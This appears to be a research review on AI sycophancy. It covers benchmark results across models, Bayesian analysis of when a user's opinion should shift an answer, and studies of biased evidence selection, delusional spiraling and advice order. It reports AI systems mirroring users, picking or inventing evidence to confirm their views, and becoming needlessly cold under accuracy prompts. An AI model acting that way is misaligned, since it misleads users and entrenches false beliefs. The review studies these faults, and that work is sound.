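| Fu and colleagues: shift with a stated opinion | o4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.7, Granite 4.1 8B, Kimi K2.5, MiMo-V2-Flash, Nova Lite, Phi-4 | Qwen3 32B (1.1) | Llama 3.3 70B (10.3) |
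| Bhattacharjee and colleagues: effect of a matching profile | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 (+0.3 points) | GPT-4o Mini (+21.4 points) |
| *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*: mean score | Ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek-V4, Doubao Seed 1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.8 (all above 4.3) |
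| *FIGS*: sycophancy failures | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.6 (26.2%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (64.4%) |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because each test has its own definition of failure. Within rows, Claude models often do well and Gemini models often do badly, but both have exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models most swayed by a memory profile.

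The newest models respond strongly to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. In *FIGS*, a prompt to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. This worked better than Bhalla and Gligorić's instruction to older models not to be sycophantic. But the same prompt also made all eight models colder in conversations where the user deserved support. Gemini's failures of this kind rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%.

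## When a user's view should change the answer

An assistant ought to make some of the changes that researchers count as sycophancy. A user may know something the assistant doesn't, and the answer to some questions depends partly on what the user wants. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should change its answer for the opponent in the city-centre example, who says "I'm convinced it shouldn't" and gives no reason.

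### What the user knows and what the user wants

In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Caulfield recalls describing a scene from *Romancing the Stone* to an AI film tool while it was playing on the television. In the scene, a woman finds Danny DeVito's character under a table and beats him up. The tool replied that Caulfield had probably misremembered a milder scene. The tool was relying on scraps of text from the web while Caulfield was watching the film, so the user's description was much better evidence.

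People are also usually the best source on their own circumstances. In another of Caulfield's examples, someone enters next year's expected income in a budget, and the software rejects the figure because they earned half as much last year, but the user knows a contract is coming. Caulfield concludes that no rule can require a model to always correct mistaken users, because sometimes the model is the one mistaken. This is a problem for the error-only rule, under which an assistant speaks up whenever it thinks the user is wrong.

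In a personal decision, such as whether to do a doctorate, the user's wishes are reasons in themselves. If a user badly wants to do one, the assistant should take that into account in its recommendation. But if they add that they are sure to get a lectureship afterwards, the assistant should not change its estimate of their job prospects, because their eagerness is not evidence about the academic job market. On pure matters of taste, such as the colour of one's own bedroom, the user's view decides almost everything.

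A user's view can also define a task. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) contrast two requests in *Pander Score*. In one, a user preparing for a debate wants talking points in favour of school uniforms, and the assistant can simply write them. In the other, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. If the assistant thinks the doctor has misread the symptoms, it should say so. All 18 models in the study went along with users' claims more readily when the claims were part of an instruction than when they came up in conversation.

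### A bare opinion on a contested question

The opponent offers no facts and sets no task. Researchers disagree about whether a bare opinion like this is evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić do not treat it as evidence, because a statement of certainty adds no fact or argument, and they count any shift it causes as sycophancy. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational listener should treat an opinion as evidence. Botas and colleagues accept that users sometimes bring evidence, but they try to keep it out of their test. They chose 349 claims on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and removed any message that introduced new evidence.

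Atwell and colleagues are right in principle, because people's opinions partly reflect what they have seen and read. But an opinion is evidence only to the extent that people hold it more often when it is true than when it is false. Car-free centres have plenty of supporters and opponents whether or not the policy would work in a particular city, and the assistant already knows this, so it learns very little from one more opponent. It does learn that at least one resident would dislike the closure, which matters slightly if the question is partly about what residents want. But the city has many other residents, and the assistant has no reason to give extra weight to the one it is talking to.

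### Counting the same view twice

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that a piece of evidence justifies. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the user with a cold is sure that antibiotics work because they took some last winter and recovered in about a week. People usually recover from colds without antibiotics, so the ratio is close to 1 and the recovery should barely change anyone's mind.

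For a fuller example, take a question with a right answer, such as whether closing the centre would raise the takings of its shops. The assistant starts with even odds. The user leans towards yes, and people with the user's information are right 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 in favour of yes. The assistant has separate evidence of a kind that is right 80% of the time, and it points to no. That gives a ratio of 4 against, which means dividing the odds by 4:

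1 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 to 1 are a probability of 27%, up from the 20% the assistant would have given without the user's view. This shift is updating, and the assistant should make the same one for anyone whose opinion is equally reliable. If it shifts further because the opinion is the user's, it is mirroring.

The user then has to combine the answer with their own view, and their conclusion depends on what they think the answer contains.

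| What the assistant reports | How the user treats it | User's final odds | User's final probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own evidence only (20%) | As independent | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Its pooled opinion (27%) | As already including their view | 0.375 | 27% |
| Its pooled opinion (27%) | As independent | 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.5625 | 36% |
| The user's own yes, mirrored | As independent and right 80% of the time | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 86% |

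In the third row, the assistant weighs the evidence correctly and reports the result honestly, but the user counts their own view twice and ends up at 36%. Mirroring does far more damage because it leaves the user fairly sure of yes when the evidence as a whole pointed to no. If they ask again and trust a second mirrored yes as much as the first, they reach 96%.

An assistant should therefore say whether its opinion already takes the user's into account. It might say, "Going only by the evidence I have, I'd put it at 20%. Taking your view into account, I'd say 27%." This matters even more when the assistant has inferred the user's view from memory, because the user may not realise that their own view is included and needs discounting. The assistant can say this truthfully only if it has formed an opinion without the user's view, which may require a separate step.

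The calculation also assumes that the user and the assistant have different evidence. If both rely on the same newspaper article, the user's view adds no new evidence and the right answer stays at 20%. This overlap is probably common, since companies train assistants on much of what their users read.

### The third-party test

Nobody knows the right likelihood ratio for most opinions, so researchers can't easily check whether a model has moved too far toward a user's view, but they can check whether it moves as far when someone else holds that view. If "I think it will" moves a model more than "Emma thinks it will", and the model has no reason to think the user knows more than Emma, the extra movement is hard to defend as updating on evidence.

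Atwell and colleagues ran this comparison on three tasks: predicting how a negotiation or other conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome when the prompt contained no opinion, when a person with a common first name predicted the outcome, and when the user predicted it. They measured the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In natural logs, the 60%-reliable user above would justify a shift of 0.41.

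| Model | Total shift for the user's opinion | Shift for someone else's opinion | Extra shift because it was the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the published figures, the two parts don't always add up to the total. The Llama models' answers barely changed when a stranger held the opinion but shifted a lot when the user did. GPT-4o Mini's answers shifted mostly because somebody held the opinion, and only slightly more when that person was the user. A test that only compared answers with and without the user's opinion would have rated GPT-4o Mini as more sycophantic than Phi-4, even though GPT-4o Mini's extra shift for the user was less than half as large as Phi-4's.

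The stranger's opinion is an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, mentioning it may suggest that the user agrees with it. Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee that the shift is the right size. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities that obey Bayes' rule, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, partly because the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 0.66.

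They therefore added a second measure, which uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability a model should assign given its own earlier estimates. When a model already overestimated the probability of an outcome, the user's prediction of that outcome usually increased the error. When the model underestimated it, the user's prediction usually reduced the error, but only by luck, so mirroring the user can make an answer more accurate without improving the model's reasoning.

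The third-party test also works for personal decisions. An assistant should give the same advice for "My friend longs to do a doctorate, should she?" as for "I long to do a doctorate, should I?" if the details are the same. The longing is relevant in both cases, so any difference in the advice would come from whether the user is the one who has it.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim that a wrong answer was right and varied who made it. The models accepted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a more trustworthy source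 backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, but this made little difference. At least on factual questions, the user's influence doesn't seem to depend on whether the model has a user to please. Shapira and colleagues see this kind of sycophancy as a fault in the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information, where the model gives too much weight to an unsupported claim.

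It is hard to remove a model's deference to users without also making it less responsive to reliable sources. In one test, half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructing models not to defer to the user lowered both rates. In two small open models, switching off 1,000 of the internal weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to correct information from reliable sources.

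A low sycophancy score can be a sign of stubbornness, as Botas and colleagues warn about their own measure. An assistant that never changed its mind would satisfy stance consistency perfectly, but it would also ignore the opponent who points out that ambulances have to cross the centre. A fair test has to give the assistant real evidence as well as bare opinions. Bhalla and Gligorić tested Claude Sonnet this way and found that it still responded to evidence after their method had made it resistant to bare opinions.

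### Choosing evidence to fit the user's view

An assistant can reinforce a user's view without stating any opinion, simply by choosing examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant picks its examples impartially. The user sees some initial evidence, d₀, forms a guess and tells it to the assistant. The assistant replies with an example, d₁, chosen to fit the guess. Averaged over all the guesses that users might make and the examples they might receive, the probability they give to any hypothesis h stays the same:

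average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

A user who keeps seeing examples that fit the same guess becomes surer of it. But users with different guesses move in different directions, and these movements cancel out, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. Impartial examples would gradually have moved all of them towards it.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. They guessed three times, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence before the second and third guesses. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel their guess was confirmed, although the sequence fits both rules.

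| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Of the participants who used a fifth chatbot, which was instructed to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one designed to confirm guesses. Participants did best with the random list, which in effect applied stance consistency to examples instead of opinions, though about 70% of them still failed. That group also had the most missing data, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Batista and Griffiths note that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, so people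 may respond differently when the subject is their politics. They add that in creative work, going along with the user's idea is often right.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens over a long conversation. Their user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

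1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure of yes will say yes 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
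4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the user's view in the earlier example. Once the user has heard twelve more replies for one side than for the other, they are over 99% sure. An early lean toward one side tends to grow, because the user becomes more likely to state that view, and stating it brings more support for it.

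The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but happened half the time with an always sycophantic one. The rate rose significantly even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

They then tried two remedies. In the first, the chatbot could report only true evidence but still chose which piece to mention. In the second, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. Each remedy made users less likely to be misled, but neither removed the effect of sycophancy. Informed users were most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because they noticed and discounted anything more blatant. Even with both remedies, sycophancy increased the risk, and a truthful chatbot misled informed users more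 often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder for users to detect.

The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, and their simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources to consult, so the rates aren't forecasts. But the result shows that careful reasoning and a general warning may not be enough. The informed user knows that the chatbot is sometimes sycophantic, but not which replies to discount. An assistant could supply some of that information by saying each time whether its opinion took the user's into account. This would not reveal a biased choice of facts, which could occur even if the assistant withheld its opinions from everyone.

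### Yes-men

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluations of them. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a manager has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best setting for a design. A worker can study the problem to get a better estimate, which becomes more accurate with more effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can reward the worker only for how close the two estimates are. This encourages careful work, because two estimates that are both near the truth will be near each other. But it also encourages the worker to find out what the manager thinks and report it back. Prendergast argues that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers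 honest.

Training an assistant resembles this when raters can't check the answer. A rater who doesn't know whether a city should close its centre may compare the assistant's answer with their own view, and training on such ratings rewards agreement. The resemblance is weaker for arithmetic, where the rater can check the sum.

Prendergast's theory also explains less about how a trained model behaves. A yes-man hides what he knows, whereas small models don't seem to settle on their own answer before agreeing with the user. A yes-man would also have no reason to conform if his manager would never see the report, yet hiding the answer from the user made little difference in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. Models also give weight to users' claims before any training on ratings. The theory therefore helps to explain why such training can increase mirroring, but not why mirroring starts.

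Some conformity in organisations is reasonable. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a superior's instruction contains information that a subordinate can't ignore, even when their own evidence contradicts it. The assistant's move from 20% to 27% is a similar response to information from the user. Kim and Ryu also describe the opposite temptation, which is to defy the superior to look well informed. Developers could create a similar problem if they rewarded disagreement as a sign of independence.

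Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that effort and honesty don't have to conflict, because a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Atwell and colleagues' training has a similar aim, since it rewards consistency with Bayes' rule instead of approval from a rater.

Managers can also use a simpler remedy and withhold their own estimate until the worker has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear instead, perhaps to show dominance or because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Someone consulting an assistant in private rarely has either motive, and can ask for its opinion before giving their own.

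## What happens when the assistant speaks first

A user who asks for the assistant's opinion before giving their own largely avoids mirroring, but then has to make up their mind after hearing the assistant's answer. Psychologists have studied this situation for half a century, mostly using questions with numerical answers, and several teams have now run similar experiments with AI as the adviser. Hearing an answer first changes people's judgement, but committing to a view beforehand also has drawbacks. Which order is better depends on how good the advice is and how much time people have.

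### Anchors

The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, although everyone had watched the number come off a wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first value and adjust it, but usually stop too soon.

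People can also anchor on a value they produced themselves. The same article describes students who had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. A user who forms a view before consulting an assistant can therefore still anchor on their own first thought.

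In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins warns against treating every anchor as a mistake. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for, as long as they adjust enough for the difference. In the classic anchoring experiment, the number on the wheel contained no information about the United Nations, whereas an assistant's answer usually contains some information about the question. So an experiment in which people move towards an AI's answer doesn't show that they were wrong to move unless it also shows how good the answer was, or how people respond when they see the same answer at a different point.

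### Weight of advice

The standard experiment is the judge–advisor system, which researchers trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, makes a first estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

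If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. A judge who reacts against it and drops to 30 scores −0.5. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it can't be used to measure the effect of advice that only makes the judge more confident.

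If advice is honest and independent of a person's own estimate, it is generally reasonable to weight the two about equally, because averaging them cancels some of the error in each. On average, people move only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

The formula also needs a first estimate. The silent user in the city-centre example may not have one, and asking for it would change the situation. Researchers can measure the effect on such people only by comparing groups. In the wheel experiment, the groups' medians differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point gap between the two anchors. This comparison can't identify which individuals the wheel influenced.

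Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied a version of the measure to 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Their mean weight of advice was 0.51 overall, 0.48 with no time limit and 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

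The AI made the experts more accurate on the whole. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the right side followed the AI to the wrong one. In 29 cases, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

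The weight of 0.51 is probably somewhat too high. To keep every score between 0 and 1, the researchers ignored the direction of each change. Under their formula, the judge who drops from 40 to 30 after hearing 60 scores 0.25 instead of −0.5. An expert whose second estimate changed at random would therefore still seem to have moved towards the AI. A regression that accounted for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. Some of that could come from looking at the image a second time, which the study can't rule out because no group repeated the task without AI. Few of the experts would have remembered their first estimates after two weeks, so they were more like people who hear advice first than people who have just committed to an estimate.

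### Guessing before or after the advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found in five studies that, when the advice was sensible, people who heard it first ended up further from it than people who guessed first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. The other half guessed, received the advice and could then revise their guess. The researchers said the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

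People who received the advice first gave fewer answers close to it. They used it as a starting point and moved away from it, which the researchers call the push-away effect. They were also less confident in the advice. People who had already guessed tended to adopt the advice if it was close to their guess and ignore it if it was far off.

An experiment with 1,232 people included bad advice, such as telling participants that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. This time, people who heard the advice first stayed too close to it and became less accurate. Starting from the advice and adjusting by a moderate amount can explain both results. Adjusting a good estimate usually makes it worse, and a moderate adjustment isn't enough to correct a terrible one. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, but both groups did better than people who received no advice.

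Other research suggests that having their own view can lead people to make poor use of good advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group knew what each food was and made an estimate before seeing five other people's. The other group saw six people's estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they couldn't form a view beforehand.

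The students who didn't know what the food was had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who had made their own estimate first. Students in the second group kept their estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases after seeing five others. They had six estimates to draw on, but were no more accurate than a simple average of two random ones. They were also more confident than the first group.

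In a second study, the researchers named the food but didn't ask for a first estimate, and the results were almost the same (errors of 76 and 66). Apparently, knowing enough to form a view was enough to entrench people, even if they didn't have to state it. If so, an assistant can't keep users open-minded just by not asking what they think, because users with an unstated view may discount its answer as much as those who have stated theirs.

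These results seem to contradict those of Rader and colleagues, but the tasks were different. The students who did best at estimating calories had six estimates and no knowledge of their own to add, so answering close to the average was a good strategy. Someone using an assistant typically gets one answer and knows something about the question, which is closer to guessing ages from a photograph. A user with only one adviser can't tell that an estimate is an outlier unless they have something to compare it with, such as their own first guess.

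### Doctors and vets

Professionals also behave differently depending on whether they or the AI goes first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to check each for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven of the vets saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

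When the AI flagged a finding, the vets who saw its assessment from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had committed first. The flag, a red triangle, appeared only when the AI was at least 60% confident, which allows a better test of the flag's effect. Vets who saw the AI's assessment first reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. For the vets who committed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. That group hardly revised anything, so most of its 15-point jump must reflect the X-rays themselves. The other group's jump was 28 points, and the 13-point difference between the groups is a fairer estimate of the triangle's effect.

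The vets who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's, or 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with it. They also found the AI less useful and were less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Committing first helped them when the AI was wrong. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, they were right in 66% of these cases, compared with 62% for the other group. But they did worse when the AI was right, at 94% compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%, and both groups did worse than the AI alone (94%). With so few vets, even the larger difference between 71% and 65% is uncertain.

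*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors diagnosed written cases and suggested next steps, and other doctors graded their answers without knowing which group they came from. Those who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, but the difference was not significant. Doctors using only conventional resources averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's assessment first did better by 8.9 percentage points.

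This experiment also shows how a doctor who goes first can influence the AI. The researchers told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same message. They compared its diagnoses with doctors' initial ones in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when it hadn't seen them and its list was checked against that of a doctor working on the same case. The doctors who went first kept their own judgement independent, but the second opinion they got was less so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that this influence can help as well as harm.

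### Thinking alone first

The tasks so far have had right answers. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task closer to the city-centre question. They asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. A company that had polluted the water was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits, and each participant had to decide whether to accept and write an essay explaining why. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet.

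Participants had either ten or thirty minutes. Each had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could answer questions about the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors and repetition. The one-sidedness score is the difference between the number of arguments for the deal and the number against it.

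| Time and measure | Chatbot early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes: essay score | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes: essay score | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| 30 minutes: one-sidedness | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| 30 minutes: documents recalled (of 7) | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who had ten minutes to write their essays scored higher if they used the chatbot from the start, while those who had thirty minutes scored higher if they began alone. The differences between individual groups' scores at thirty minutes weren't statistically significant, but the reversal between ten and thirty minutes was. Extra time seems to have done little for people who started with the chatbot, even though they also had twenty minutes on their own after their access ended. Having thirty minutes instead of ten added only 0.3 arguments that the chatbot hadn't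 made to their essays, compared with 1.8 for people who used it late.

Thinking alone had a drawback too, since the people who never had the chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays. Those who got it late made about as many arguments but balanced them better. Eight of them had argued only against the deal before using it, then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. So an assistant consulted late can still soften a view someone has started to form, at least if it supplies arguments for the other side. But the scores measure how well people argued, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hearing the chatbot's own opinion.

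### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone with no view may be right not to have one yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI makes people less willing to leave a question open. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following it would rarely be sensible.

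| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | On request, recorded | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | On request, recorded | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |
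| 4, with money at stake | Automatically | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

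This is a much stronger response to advice than the usual 30% weight. One reason may be that many participants had no answer of their own to defend. But the researchers deliberately used unreliable advice, and people might respond differently to a model that is usually right, and might be right to do so. The study also didn't test whether having participants answer first would have helped, since the comparison group had no AI.

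Asking for a view first might also discourage people from saying they don't have one. Only Experiment 2 asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, and even without AI, they answered "I don't know" only about a fifth of the time. The researchers suspect that the rating encouraged guessing. An assistant that asks "What do you think?" could have a similar effect unless it makes clear that "I'm not sure" is an acceptable reply.

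### Junior members first

Courts and committees faced the problem of speaking order long before AI. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, quote a Talmudic rule that in capital cases the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches, give their opinions first. If the most senior judge began, the others might keep their doubts to themselves. Ottaviani and Sørensen see a similar principle in legal systems where cases start in lower courts and move up to more expert ones.

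Ottaviani and Sørensen used a mathematical model to test whether the least expert member of a committee should speak first. In the model, each member has some private information and wants to look well informed. This can lead to herding, where a member withholds information that contradicts what others have said and agrees with them instead. Herding can happen in any speaking order. A well-chosen order draws out more information but not all of it, and having the least expert speak first isn't always best. A committee of more skilled experts can even do worse, because its members herd more.

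An example shows why the best order varies. Suppose two committee members each back whichever answer looks likelier, given their own evidence and what they have heard. The junior's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the senior's has a ratio of 4. If the committee starts with even odds, the junior should go first. The junior will then report what their own evidence suggests, and the senior will still follow their own stronger evidence, so everyone learns what both of them know. If the senior goes first and says yes, the odds rise to 4 to 1, and the junior will say yes whatever their own evidence shows.

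Now suppose everyone starts out thinking that yes is three times as likely as no. A junior who goes first will say yes whatever their evidence, because weak evidence for no only lowers the odds of yes to 2 to 1. But if the senior goes first and says no, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1. This is close enough to even for the junior's evidence to decide what they say, so the committee learns more with the senior first. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on a model with two experts, concludes that senior-first generally works better than junior-first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better than either.

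The theory fits assistants only loosely. A person consulting one in private has no reputation to protect, and so has less reason than a junior judge to hide what they think. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI itself tended to conform when it went second. The Talmudic rule assumes that senior judges won't just repeat what junior ones have said, but an assistant may repeat what a user has said.

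Users can get around this by writing down their view, asking the assistant a neutral question that doesn't reveal it, and then comparing the two answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes enforcing the first step with software that hides the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on AI or entrench a wrong estimate. People may also find it hard to keep their view to themselves. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that thinking a decision through before seeking advice makes people more likely to reveal their conclusion, which then anchors the adviser.

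### From estimates to opinions

Most of these experiments used questions with right answers, and some of their lessons don't apply to contested questions. Averaging two estimates of a tumour cell percentage makes sense because the errors partly cancel. But if the supporter values quiet streets and the opponent values easy access by car, a position halfway between them doesn't cancel any error, so a weight of 0.5 isn't a benchmark for moral and political opinions. Researchers also can't use accuracy to judge whether an anchored user is worse off. They have to look at how the user reasoned, as Zhi and colleagues did when they counted arguments on both sides.

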